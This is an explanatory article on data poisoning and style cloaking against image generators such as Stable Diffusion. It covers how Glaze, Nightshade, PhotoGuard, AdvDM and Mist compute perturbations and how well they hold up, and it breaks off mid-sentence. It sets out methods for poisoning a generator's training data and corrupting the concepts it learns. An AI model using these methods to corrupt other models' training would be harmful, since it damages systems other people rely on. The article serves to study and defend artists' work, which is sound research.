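# Data poisoning and style cloaking against image generation models, and why human viewers are unaffected

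## How image generators learn from pictures, and three uses an image owner may want to stop

Data poisoning and style cloaking alter images before publication so that an image generator trained on them learns something false, while people viewing them notice little or no change. Artists use these methods mainly against *style mimicry*, the use of a generator to make new images in a particular artist's style. Both methods use a *perturbation*, a small, computed change to an image's pixel values. A *cloak* is a perturbation meant to keep a model from reproducing an image's style or subject after being adapted to that image. A *poison image* is a training image made to corrupt a model's output for a chosen word or style, for example by making the word "dog" produce cats. The effect of both methods depends on how a generator processes images during training.

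### Encoder, latent, denoiser, decoder

Most of these generators are latent diffusion models. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computation. They observed that most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that people cannot perceive, all of which a diffusion model must process if it works directly on pixels. Training the strongest pixel-based models took 150 to 1,000 GPU days. In the latent design, one network, the *encoder*, compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, the *latent*, and a second, the *decoder*, turns a latent back into an image close to the original. A third network, the *denoiser*, works only on latents. By 2023 almost all state-of-the-art generators used this design, according to Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) in *Nightshade*, and the review *Diffusion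 Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) still describes the same parts.

Rombach and colleagues tried several degrees of compression and got good results when the encoder shrank each side of the image by a factor of 4 to 16. At a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, each holding a few numbers. They trained the encoder and decoder to give reconstructions that look right to people, and they describe the latent space as one without the imperceptible detail. Some changes too small to see still affect the latent, however, and cloaking depends on them. People notice shapes, colours and brushwork and overlook faint differences scattered across a picture. The encoder computes its output from all the pixel values, so many faint differences, each chosen to shift that output in the same direction, can add up to a different latent.

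### One painting, one training step

Take a painting with the caption "mountain range by Vincent van Gogh", an example from Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*. The encoder computes the painting's latent, $z$. The training program then draws a random time step $t$ and an array of random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the latent, and mixes the two:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

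The weights $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ follow a fixed schedule, from almost no noise to almost nothing else. Separately, a text encoder converts the caption into a list of vectors, $c$. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent, the time step and the caption vectors, and outputs a prediction of the noise. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the noise that the program actually added:

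$$\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \|_2^2$$

The program adjusts the denoiser's weights $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers this number, then goes on to the next picture. In Rombach and colleagues' system, it also adjusted the text encoder.

The caption influences the denoiser through *cross-attention*. At several layers, the denoiser computes a score for each pairing of a position in the latent with a vector from the caption. For each position, it turns the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to mix in the caption's information. In symbols, this is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $Q$ comes from the latent and $K$ and $V$ come from the text. The weights determine which parts of the text influence which regions of the image, as *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) explains. After training on enough captioned pictures, the denoiser removes noise differently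 when the caption includes "van Gogh", and the model represents van Gogh's style only through that difference.

To generate a picture, the program starts with a latent of pure noise, applies the denoiser repeatedly with the user's prompt as the caption, and passes the result through the decoder once. The training step above does not use the decoder, and the denoiser never receives pixels. The painting affects training only through its latent and its caption, which is why so many protections target the encoder.

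Stable Diffusion, the open-source generator in most of the experiments on cloaks and poison, takes its text encoder from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs share one space. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains that, for a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairings and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Because CLIP can score how well a picture fits a phrase, researchers also use it to measure whether a protection worked, for example by checking whether an imitation still belongs to the artist's genre.

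### Training from scratch, continued training and fine-tuning

Training from scratch produces a *base model*, a general-purpose image generator not yet adapted to particular images. The training data are 500 million to 5 billion images scraped from the web, with captions taken from the ALT text that web pages supply in case an image fails to load. Collectors do little filtering beyond dropping pairs whose caption is too short or matches the image poorly. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU hours, or $600,000, according to the Nightshade paper by Shan and colleagues.

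That expense is why developers use continued training, in which they train an existing model further on newly collected data. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were each trained from an earlier version in this way, and companies such as NovelAI and Lensa AI continue training public models for their own products. For someone who posts images today, continued training matters more than the rare model trained from scratch, because developers can use new pictures in a model's next update.

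*Fine-tuning* is further training of a base model on a small set of images, such as one artist's work. The three common methods differ in which parameters they change.

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) changes the most of the model, because it trains all layers. It starts from three to five pictures of one subject, such as a dog, and captions each "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare string with almost no prior meaning to the model. To keep the word "dog" from coming to mean only this one dog, it mixes in about 1,000 dog pictures that the model generated beforehand. The whole run takes around five minutes on one data-centre GPU.

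LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices beside them. A 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix holds a million numbers. LoRA might represent the change to it as the product of a 1,000-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-1,000 matrix, which together hold 16,000. *LoRA* (2021) proposed the method for language models and cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. The resulting files are small enough to share easily, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes the growing number of ready-made modules on the sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face.

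Textual inversion, introduced in *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022), freezes the whole generator and searches for a single new word vector, so that the prompt "a photo of" followed by that word reproduces three to five example images of an object or a style. The search uses the same noise-prediction loss as ordinary training. A single vector limits how faithfully the method can reproduce a subject. In a user study by Ruiz and colleagues, who also developed DreamBooth, raters found DreamBooth truer to the subject in 68% of comparisons and textual inversion in 22%.

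An artist who posts a cloaked image cannot know whether a stranger will use it to train every weight in the denoiser, a few added matrices or one vector.

### Adversarial examples and poisoned data

People used perturbations against classifiers, the networks that assign an image to a category, before using them against image generators. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that an imperceptible change to a picture could alter a network's prediction at will, and named the altered picture an *adversarial example*. To make one, someone searches for the small change that misleads the network most. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy call such changes "intentionally worst-case perturbations" in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The 2013 paper also found that a picture altered to mislead one network often misleads another with different settings or training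 data. This is now called *transfer*, and the model used to compute the perturbation is called the *surrogate model*. Image owners depend on transfer whenever the model later trained on their work differs from their surrogate.

Unlike an adversarial example, which acts on a trained model, data poisoning acts before training is finished. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data.

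The crudest poison is a mislabelled image, or "dirty-label" poison, such as a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog. In the Nightshade paper's tests, 500 to 1,000 such pairs corrupted a chosen concept in image generators. But a person or an automatic filter can spot the mismatch by comparing the picture with its caption.

"Clean-label" poison images have correct captions, and only their pixels carry the attack. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) controlled a classifier's answer for one chosen picture. They needed a single poison image when the victim adapted an existing network, and about 50 when the victim trained the whole network. Overall accuracy stayed intact, so checking it would not reveal the attack. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, makes the same point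 about clean-label attacks in general. These classifiers had far smaller training sets than image generators do, so the counts do not apply to generators.

Cloaked art almost has to be clean-label, because the artist publishes her own painting under her own name and a mimic may write new captions anyway. In the experiments on Glaze, a captioning model described each picture and the researchers added the artist's name, so the artist could influence training only through the pixels.

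### Choosing what to stop

An image owner has to decide first which use to prevent, because the tools differ and one does poorly at another's job.

**Mimicry by fine-tuning.** Shan and colleagues estimate in the Glaze paper that a mimic needs an open base model, as few as 20 pictures by the artist, and less than 20 minutes on a low-end consumer graphics card. The first well-known victim was the American artist Hollie Mengert, whose style a Reddit user reproduced in a model and gave away. Artists can respond to this threat with a style cloak such as Glaze, keeping the originals and posting cloaked copies. The mimic has the downloaded copies and the base model's weights, and Shan and colleagues assume that the mimic also has full knowledge of the protection. The artist cannot revise a copy that somebody has already saved, but the mimic can try *cleaning* it (processing the image to remove the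 perturbation), switch to another base model or wait for better methods.

Cloaking new work also doesn't help some artists, because it has no effect on a model that has already learned from their originals. The prompt "a painting in the style of Greg Rutkowski" produced imitations of that Polish artist without any fine-tuning, because the training data included many of his pictures labeled with his name.

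**Training of a base model.** Companies and projects scrape the web for images to train base models, and an image owner can respond with poison images, of which Nightshade is the main example. The trainer holds millions or billions of files, and she contributes a tiny share of them. She needs an open-source model to compute the poison, but no access to the trainer's pipeline. She has to publish her images before the trainer decides what to collect, what to filter out and when to train. Poison images corrupt a concept for everyone who uses the model, but they do not by themselves keep her style out of it. Shan and colleagues propose them as a deterrent against scrapers that ignore opt-out lists and do-not-crawl notices, which works only if trainers believe that enough poison is in circulation.

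**Editing of a single picture.** Latent diffusion models can also fill in a masked region of an existing image (inpainting), so someone who downloads one photograph can put its subject in a new scene without training a model. PhotoGuard adds a perturbation to the photograph that interferes with the edit. The perturbation is an adversarial example rather than poison because the editor uses a model that is already trained. The owner must still add it before the photograph is downloaded, but its protection does not depend on how many of her other pictures are online unprotected, whereas a style cloak's protection depends heavily on that number.

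The evidence that the tools are poor substitutes for one another comes from the developers of Glaze and Nightshade, who had an interest in finding the alternatives worse, but their reasons are plausible. They argue that PhotoGuard suppresses all the information in a latent indiscriminately, so it uses its *perturbation budget* (the limit on how far the image may change) on shapes and positions that a mimic doesn't need to copy. They also found that their own Glaze performed badly when they adapted it to poison a base model. Cloaking is designed for cases where most of the 10 to 20 images in a fine-tuning set are cloaked, while poisoned images have to outweigh a large number of clean pictures of the same thing.

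### From face photographs to paintings

The University of Chicago group behind Glaze and Nightshade began with faces. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, wanted to let people post photographs without supplying training data to facial recognition companies such as Clearview.ai, which had collected more than three billion pictures from the web. A Fawkes user picks a photograph $x_T$ of somebody who looks quite different, and the program searches for a perturbation $\delta$ of her own photograph $x$ that solves

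$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\, \Phi(x \oplus \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < \rho$$

where $\Phi$ is a network that turns a face into a list of features and $\rho$ is the budget. To a viewer the cloaked photograph still shows her. In the features it lies close to the other person. A company that trains on such photographs learns the wrong features for her name, and its model then fails to match an ordinary picture of her from a street camera.

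In the group's own tests, this protected users more than 95% of the time, and it succeeded every time against the commercial services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. Uncloaked photographs weakened the protection, and few people control every picture of themselves. When half of the training images were uncloaked, success stayed above 80% only with the help of an extra decoy identity. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that a tracker with many uncloaked photographs could defeat the scheme.

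In September 2022, professional artists contacted Shan and colleagues about image generators. Withdrawing their work from the web was a poor option. In a later survey of 1,207 artists, over 95% posted their art online, and more than half of those who expected to cut back thought doing so would significantly hurt their careers. The face-cloaking tools Fawkes and LowKey gave little protection against mimicry of art, even when the cloaks were highly visible. Shan and colleagues attributed this to differences between the encoders. A face recognition network keeps mainly what identifies a person, whereas a generator's encoder must keep enough to rebuild the whole picture, so shifting its output by the same amount requires a larger change to the pixels. They then developed Glaze, which concentrates the change on style. The 2023 Glaze paper also reports on countermeasures used against the tool after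 its release to artists. A second paper that year presented Nightshade, when its release was still planned.

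## Computing a style cloak: the steps of Glaze and its first results

To find out whether face cloaks could protect paintings, Shan and colleagues adapted Fawkes. They replaced its face recognition network with an image generator's encoder and moved each painting's latent towards that of a random painting by another artist. Only 41.0% of the artists who judged the resulting imitations considered the protection successful, the best score among the three older tools the team adapted. Fawkes had the same limit on visible change as Glaze, so its low score came from how it changed the paintings within that limit.

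The choice of target matters a great deal because two paintings by different artists differ in subject and layout as well as in style. Real latents do not divide neatly into content and style, but suppose that 80 units of the squared distance between two latents come from content, because one picture shows a harbour and the other a face, and 20 come from style. If the budget allows a reduction of 10 units, spread in proportion, then 8 go towards making the harbour's latent resemble that of a face, leaving 2 for style. A mimic who wants only the painter's style is barely hindered. If both pictures show the same harbour, almost all of the distance, and therefore almost all of the reduction, comes from style.

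"We only need to change the style features," Shan explained in UChicago News' *UChicago scientists develop new tool to protect artists from AI mimicry*. But nobody can identify which numbers in a latent hold the style. Impressionism probably depends more on colour and cubism more on shape, and one artist's style can appear differently from picture to picture. Glaze avoids having to define style by using a second picture with the same content in another style.

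### Choosing the target style

When a watercolour painter wants to post a view of a harbour, Glaze first chooses a target style, $T$, and later moves her pictures towards it. For the 2023 experiments, Shan and colleagues collected 1,119 candidate styles from the art dataset WikiArt by artist and genre, for example "Impressionism painting by Monet". For each candidate, the program encodes a few pictures and averages their latents to get the style's centroid. It does the same with the painter's own pictures and measures the distance from her centroid to each of the others.

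The program then sorts the candidates by distance, keeps those between the 50th and the 75th percentile (about 280 of the 1,119) and picks one at random. The percentiles refer to rank, so a style at the 60th percentile is farther from the painter's than about 60% of the candidates are, however far away the most distant one is.

The lower limit excludes styles so close to hers that confusing the two would not hinder a mimic. An impressionist whose work a model mistakes for fauvism gains little protection, because many people cannot tell the two apart. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) explain in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* that the upper limit is needed because a very different style would create too much visual noise. The painter does best to use the same target for all her work, since a model trained on pictures shifted toward different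 styles would not learn a single wrong one.

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes this step somewhat differently, as using 50 preset styles and distances between CLIP embeddings. Glaze is closed-source, so outsiders cannot easily check which description the released program follows.

### Making the style-transferred copy

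Suppose the program picks "Cubism painting by Picasso" for the harbour. In the second step, a style-transfer model, written $\Omega$, repaints the picture in that style. Shan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion for this as well. The program adds some noise to the harbour's latent, and the denoiser removes the noise with the target style as the prompt. Because the noise doesn't fully erase the picture, the boats and the quay stay roughly in place, while the prompt adds flat facets and hard edges.

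The painter never posts this copy, $\Omega(x,T)$, and no mimic trains on it. Glaze needs only its latent, as the target for the next step. The copy should differ from the watercolour in style and as little else as possible, but it doesn't have to be a good Picasso. If the style transfer also moves a boat or changes the light, the cloak will use part of its budget on those changes too.

### Optimising the cloak

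In the third step, Glaze searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that brings the latent of the watercolour close to the latent of the cubist copy without changing how the watercolour looks. It minimises

$$\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\|_2^2 \;+\; \alpha \cdot \max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta) - p,\; 0\big)$$

over all possible values of $\delta$. The symbols have the following meanings:

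- $x$ is the original picture and $x+\delta$ the cloaked one, which the painter will post.
- $\Phi$ is the encoder of the surrogate model, so $\Phi(x+\delta)$ is the cloaked picture's latent.
- $\Phi(\Omega(x,T))$ is the latent of the style-transferred copy. It stays fixed throughout the search.
- LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to people. It is zero for identical images.
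- $p$ is the perturbation budget, 0.05 in most of the experiments.
- $\alpha$ sets how heavily the program penalises a cloak that exceeds the budget.

The first term is the squared distance between the two latents. The second is zero as long as the cloak stays within the budget $p$. With $p = 0.05$, a cloak with an LPIPS of 0.04 adds nothing to the total, and one with 0.07 adds $0.02\alpha$. Because this is a penalty and not a hard limit, a finished cloak can exceed $p$ slightly if doing so reduces the first term by more than the penalty it adds.

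The search starts with the unaltered watercolour. At a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels, the program can adjust 786,432 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. It encodes the current version, computes the difference $r$ between its latent and the target, and works backwards through the encoder to find how changing each pixel value would affect the distance. The gradient of the first term is $2J^{\top}r$, where the matrix $J$ lists how much each number in the latent changes when each pixel value changes. The program then adjusts all the pixel values slightly in the direction that reduces the total, and repeats. Training a network uses the same kind of gradient to change the network's weights, but here the encoder stays fixed and only the picture changes.

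Shan and colleagues ran 500 of these steps for each picture with Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm. This took an average of 1.2 minutes on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. The resulting file still looks like a watercolour of a harbour, but its latent has moved part of the way towards that of a cubist harbour, as far as the budget allowed.

### What a model learns from the cloaked pictures

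A mimic downloads the harbour painting and a couple of dozen of the painter's other pictures, gives each a caption ending in her name, and fine-tunes a base model on them. The encoder turns each cloaked file into a shifted latent, which the denoiser trains on. The pictures have different subjects, but their latents have all shifted towards the same style and their captions all contain her name. The denoiser therefore lowers its loss by associating her name with a mixture of her style and the target's. When the mimic later asks for a castle by this painter, the denoiser produces a latent with this mixed style, and the decoder turns it into a picture that is visibly not in her style.

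The imitation can look wrong even though the cloaked original looks right. Viewers see the original's pixels, in which the cloak is too faint to notice, but the imitation starts as a latent, and the decoder renders whatever style that latent contains at full strength.

Two observations suggest that the cloak leaves content largely alone. In the Glaze experiments, a captioning model described cloaked pictures correctly, which Shan and colleagues attribute to the cloak's focus on style. Martin and colleagues examined how Glaze and Nightshade images are represented inside a network that detects and removes such perturbations. The protected images still grouped by content, with finer differences by type of protection, and did not drift overall from the originals. This supports the design only indirectly, because the network is not a generator's encoder. The finding also fits poorly with the Glaze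 team's website, which says that a model interprets a cloaked realist charcoal portrait as a modern abstract in the style of Jackson Pollock. The actual shift in style is probably more moderate.

Using a style-transferred copy seems to matter a great deal, since the adapted Fawkes reached 41.0% and Glaze more than 90%. But the comparison does not completely isolate that step. Glaze also moves all of an artist's pictures towards one style, so if the adapted Fawkes chose a different target artist for each picture, some of the gap comes from inconsistent targets.

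### How Shan and colleagues measured protection

The main evaluation covered two groups of artists. The first was four working artists, who each supplied between 26 and 34 private pictures. Shan and colleagues used perceptual hashing, a way of finding near-duplicate images, to confirm that none were in the public datasets used to train the base models. The second group was 195 historical artists from WikiArt, such as van Gogh and Monet, with 30 randomly chosen pictures each. The base models had already trained on some of the historical artists' work, which gives a mimic an advantage in copying them.

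The researchers used two base models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, the newest version in December 2022, and DALL·E-mega, an open-source model that followed the design of OpenAI's first DALL·E and produced weaker images. For each artist, they fine-tuned a model for 3,000 steps on 80% of the pictures (about 21 to 27 files). They used captions from the remaining 20% as prompts and generated five images per caption. They cloaked every picture in the fine-tuning set, using the same encoder as the mimic. These conditions favour the artist, and the team tested different encoders and partly cloaked portfolios separately.

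*Artist-rated protection success* is the share of participants who rated the protection "successful" or "very successful" on a five-level scale. Each participant saw four originals by an artist next to four imitations, and at least ten people judged every case. Most of the participants were professional artists, 1,156 of them in the first survey and 151 in a longer follow-up. They rated imitations of the four working artists and nine of the historical ones.

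Asking artists makes sense because whether an imitation captures someone's style is a matter of judgement, and artists are the people mimicry harms. But the measure counts protection as successful both when an imitation has the wrong style and when it is merely ugly. Artists also reached the survey through their professional networks, at a time when many were alarmed about image generators, and they were asked to rate a protection tool.

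*CLIP genre shift* needs no human raters, so Shan and colleagues could score all 199 artists. CLIP ranks 40 genre labels (27 historical genres and 13 kinds of digital art) by how well they fit an imitation, and the genre shift is the percentage of imitations for which the artist's real genre is not among the top three. On ordinary artworks with known labels, CLIP placed the right genre in its top three 96.4% of the time for WikiArt and 94.2% for the portfolio site ArtStation, so its labels are fairly reliable.

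Genre is a coarse measure of style. If a cloak turned one impressionist's brushwork into another's, the genre shift would be zero even though the protection had worked. The measure also ignores image quality, and Shan and colleagues use it only as a supplement. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) cites work showing that visual style comes from the interaction of colour, texture, shape and other factors, and that semantic similarity alone does not capture it.

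### Results on the models of 2022

With a budget of $p = 0.05$, Shan and colleagues obtained these results:

| Base model | Artists | Artist-rated success, uncloaked | Artist-rated success, cloaked | Genre shift, uncloaked | Genre shift, cloaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Working | 4.6% | 94.3% | 2.4% | 96.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Historical | 4.2% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 96.0% |
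| DALL·E-mega | Working | 31.9% | 97.4% | 6.4% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega | Historical | 29.8% | 96.8% | 5.8% | 97.1% |

For working artists on Stable Diffusion, the protection success rate rose from 4.6% without cloaks to 94.3% with them. The uncloaked control shows that mimicry usually worked without Glaze, so poor imitation by the model cannot explain most of the 94.3%. Poor imitation explains more of the DALL·E-mega result, where almost a third of participants rated the protection a success even when there was none. The CLIP-based measure mostly failed to detect this, with an uncloaked genre shift of only 6.4%. DALL·E-mega's score, the highest in the table, is therefore not evidence that Glaze protects better on that model.

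When the team showed artists uncloaked imitations of 23 artists and asked about the mimicry directly, 77% called it successful or very successful and another 19% called it somewhat successful. The 4.6% figure therefore doesn't mean that everyone else found the uncloaked imitations convincing.

Raising the budget $p$ above 0.05 helped little. Averaged over all the artists, the artist-rated success rate on Stable Diffusion was 93.3% at $p = 0.05$, 95.9% at 0.1 and 96.1% at 0.2. The researchers chose 0.05, at which more than 92% of the artists they surveyed were willing to post the cloaked picture.

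A mimic can also generate many images and keep the best, since each random seed gives a different picture. Shan and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt and used CLIP to look for any in the artist's real genre. They found at least one in 4.3% of cases, and more than 94% of the artists who rated these images still considered the protection successful. The researchers attribute such images to occasional bad luck with seeds. However, about 4% of cloaked imitations kept the artist's genre in the main test, and if that happened at random, a batch of 100 would contain at least one such image about 98% of the time. Unless the two tests applied CLIP differently, the failures must have clustered in a few artists or prompts for which the cloak hardly worked.

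### A different fine-tuning script

Later tests cast doubt on these figures. Hönig and colleagues used Glaze 1.1.1 at its strongest setting to cloak pictures by ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 cloaked pictures per artist with a standard Hugging Face script and made no attempt to remove the cloaks. Paid online raters then compared each imitation with one from a model trained on the artist's uncloaked pictures. A score of 50% would mean that raters could not tell the difference, and a score near zero would mean that the cloak worked almost every time.

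The raters preferred the imitation made from cloaked art in 22.2% of comparisons for quality and 30.8% for style. Hönig and colleagues calculated from the earlier Glaze results that the rate should be at most 10%. In those results, imitations succeeded in about 6% of cases with cloaks and failed in about 4% without them, and raters should prefer the cloaked version only in those cases.

The fine-tuning scripts account for at least part of the gap. When Hönig and colleagues asked for the original code, they received a DreamBooth script that ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the paper lists version 2.1. Even with uncloaked pictures, this script produced much worse imitations than the Hugging Face script. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 share an encoder, so a cloak shifts the latents equally in both. The difference must come from how the models learned from those latents, which a painter cannot influence.

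The two studies' results also cannot be reliably compared directly, because the Glaze survey asked professional artists whether a protection succeeded, while Hönig and colleagues asked paid raters which of two imitations was better. Hönig and colleagues would have preferred artists too, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. They also object that the Glaze survey made no allowance for artists whom the model imitates badly even without cloaking. The survey's uncloaked ratings provide part of that comparison, so this objection is weaker than the one about the script.

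In the 2023 results, historical artists scored only one percentage point below working artists. But the Glaze team's website now describes the tool as less effective, or not effective, for styles that base models such as SDXL already contain, and gives impressionism and van Gogh as examples.

All of these results concern a mimic who trains on the cloaked files without altering them. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of image protection, states that a protection's success against opponents who do not know about it is weak evidence of success against those who do. The Glaze team has acknowledged that one cleaning method significantly affected version 1, and researchers led by a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge later reported significant weaknesses as well. The project's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, now offers version 2.2.

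### Whether a partial shift is enough

A cloak within the budget cannot move a latent all the way to the target. Shan and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, for two reasons. One is that a generator's output is continuous. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of the distance that the cloak covers, and assume for simplicity that the latent moves in a straight line:

$$z_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Phi(x) + \lambda\,\Phi(\Omega(x,T))$$

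A cloak with a small $\lambda$ can still disrupt style imitation, for two reasons. First, a generator has no decision boundary, so every increase in $\lambda$ changes the style it learns a little more. A face recognition network, by contrast, outputs a name, and if that name is still correct at $\lambda = 0.3$, as it may be, the cloak has achieved nothing. Second, an imitation has to be good to be useful, and a blend of two styles, such as thick van Gogh brushstrokes in a realist portrait, may look incoherent long before it resembles the target.

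Continuity alone does not help the painter much, because a small enough shift still produces a change too small for anyone to notice. The threshold now depends on the judgement of the person looking at the imitation. The argument therefore depends mainly on small shifts looking bad, and whether they do varies with the pair of styles. A blend of watercolour and cubism may well clash, but a blend of two similar styles could look good, which is another reason to avoid close targets.

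The Glaze experiments give some support. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked, the artist-rated success was still 87.2%. But the smallest nonzero budget reported is 0.05, where success is already above 93%, so the results do not show what a very small shift does.

The preferences that Hönig and colleagues collected are more informative because they separate quality from style. Cloaks lowered quality scores more than style scores, which fits the claim that partial shifts spoil an image before they disguise whose style it is. For one contemporary artist, raters preferred the imitation made from cloaked art in only 22% of comparisons for quality but in 56% for style, so the cloak made the pictures worse and left the style as recognisable as before. Whether this counts as protection depends on whether a mimic's customers will accept the lower quality.

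Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) measured partial protection directly in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, using six cloaking methods other than Glaze. They cloaked 300 artworks at nine strengths and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with LoRA on one picture at a time. Their protection score is 0 if the imitation is as close to the artwork as it would be without a cloak, and 1 if it is no closer than the base model's output. Five raters chose the score at which about half of the generated images had lost the style or become too distorted to use.

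Protection was a matter of degree, as the continuity argument predicts, but it was often insufficient. Kang and colleagues protected every artwork with the same method at the same strength, with an average LPIPS of up to 0.15, nominally three times Glaze's budget. About 18% of the artworks missed the raters' threshold on each of two measures of style similarity, as did almost half of the hardest quarter. Even when an artwork just reaches the threshold, a mimic still gets usable images about half of the time.

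The scores varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between seeds, which fits the clustered failures in the Glaze data. Artworks that were hard to protect with one method also tended to be hard to protect with the others, so a painter with such a picture may gain little by switching tools.

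## Cloaks that disturb the encoder or the denoiser: PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and their successors

Glaze targets the encoder. Other methods target the denoiser by searching for a version of the picture on which it predicts the noise badly. *DCT-Shield* (2025), a paper on protecting pictures from editing, sorts earlier methods into encoder attacks, diffusion attacks and combinations of the two. In every case the owner changes only the pixels, but the methods differ in which quantity the search is meant to raise or lower.

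### PhotoGuard: a target for the encoder

PhotoGuard, which Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) presented in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, protects a photograph against editing. The simpler of its two versions searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \|\Phi(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

where $\Phi$ is the encoder and $z_{\text{target}}$ can be the latent of a plain grey image. Apart from the target, this is the first term of Glaze's objective. A grey image has no subject, layout or style, so the change is not concentrated on style as it is in Glaze.

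The limit on visible change differs too. Glaze penalises a high LPIPS for the whole picture, whereas the condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta$ limits the change in each colour value separately. PhotoGuard uses $\eta = 16/255$, so no value can move by more than 16 levels on the usual 0–255 scale.

PhotoGuard and most of the methods below use *projected gradient descent*. The program starts with the original picture and repeats four operations:

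1. It computes the objective for the current version of the picture.
2. It works backwards through the network to find out, for each colour value, whether an increase would raise or lower the objective.
3. It moves every value by the same small step in the helpful direction, however strong or weak that value's effect is.
4. If a value is now more than $\eta$ away from the original, the program moves it back to the limit. This is the projection.

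PhotoGuard runs 200 rounds with a step of 2/255.

In the simpler version, the editor's prompt still affects the result. When Salman and colleagues protected a photograph of two men and edited it with the prompt "Two men in a wedding", the edit had visible flaws, but the men still wore wedding suits. The second version therefore treats the whole editing process as one function $f$ and minimises $\|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$, so that the finished edit resembles a grey image or noise. This also removed the suits. However, it requires working backwards through every denoising step, which needed more memory than a 40 GB graphics card has, so the team used only a few of the steps.

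Salman and colleagues measured the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by comparing 60 edits of protected photographs with edits of the originals. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is higher when the sets differ more. Random noise of the same strength gave an FID of 82.6, the encoder version 130.6 and the full version 167.6. The perturbation's direction therefore matters as well as its size. However, the team looked for a random seed that edited the original convincingly and then reused it on the protected copy. An editor who tries many seeds on the protected copy might get better results.

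*MIRAGE* (2026) attributes the later focus on the encoder to the computation needed to backpropagate through the whole model. EditShield, for example, uses no target and moves the image's latent as far as possible from the original.

### AdvDM: raising the denoiser's error

AdvDM takes the loss that a mimic's training program minimises and maximises it. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, define the cloak for a latent diffusion model, in the notation used above, by

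$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\, \| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z'_t, t, c) \|_2^2, \qquad z'_t = \alpha_t\,\Phi(x+\delta) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}$ stands for the average over all time steps and all draws of noise. The method aims to make the picture very improbable under the model. Nobody can compute that probability directly, but the training loss is an upper bound on its negative logarithm. Raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the quantity it bounds also rises, so this argument gives a reason to try the method but does not prove that it works.

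The program cannot compute the average exactly either, so in each round it draws one time step and one array of noise, computes the gradient for that draw, and moves the pixels in the direction that increases the error. After many rounds, the perturbation raises the error at most noise levels.

Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM mainly against textual inversion, which leaves the denoiser unchanged. With uncloaked photographs of aeroplanes, the generated images had an FID of 54 from the originals, and 66% of them were close enough to the originals to count as matches, a measure called precision. Cloaking the photographs with a perturbation limit of 8/255 raised the FID to 186 and cut precision to about 4%. At 4/255 the FID was 117, and at 2/255 it hardly differed from the uncloaked result.

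More rounds gave a stronger cloak but took longer. Ten rounds took 1.8 seconds per picture and reached an FID of 123, while 40 took 6.3 seconds and reached 186. A thousand rounds took 167 seconds and raised the FID by only another 26 points, so the team used 40. They judged style by visual comparison, using 20 paintings by each of ten artists.

### Mist: both objectives together

Textual inversion is a favourable test for AdvDM, because the mimic uses exactly the denoiser that the search attacked. DreamBooth changes the denoiser's weights. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, compared the two objectives under both methods and then combined them by maximising

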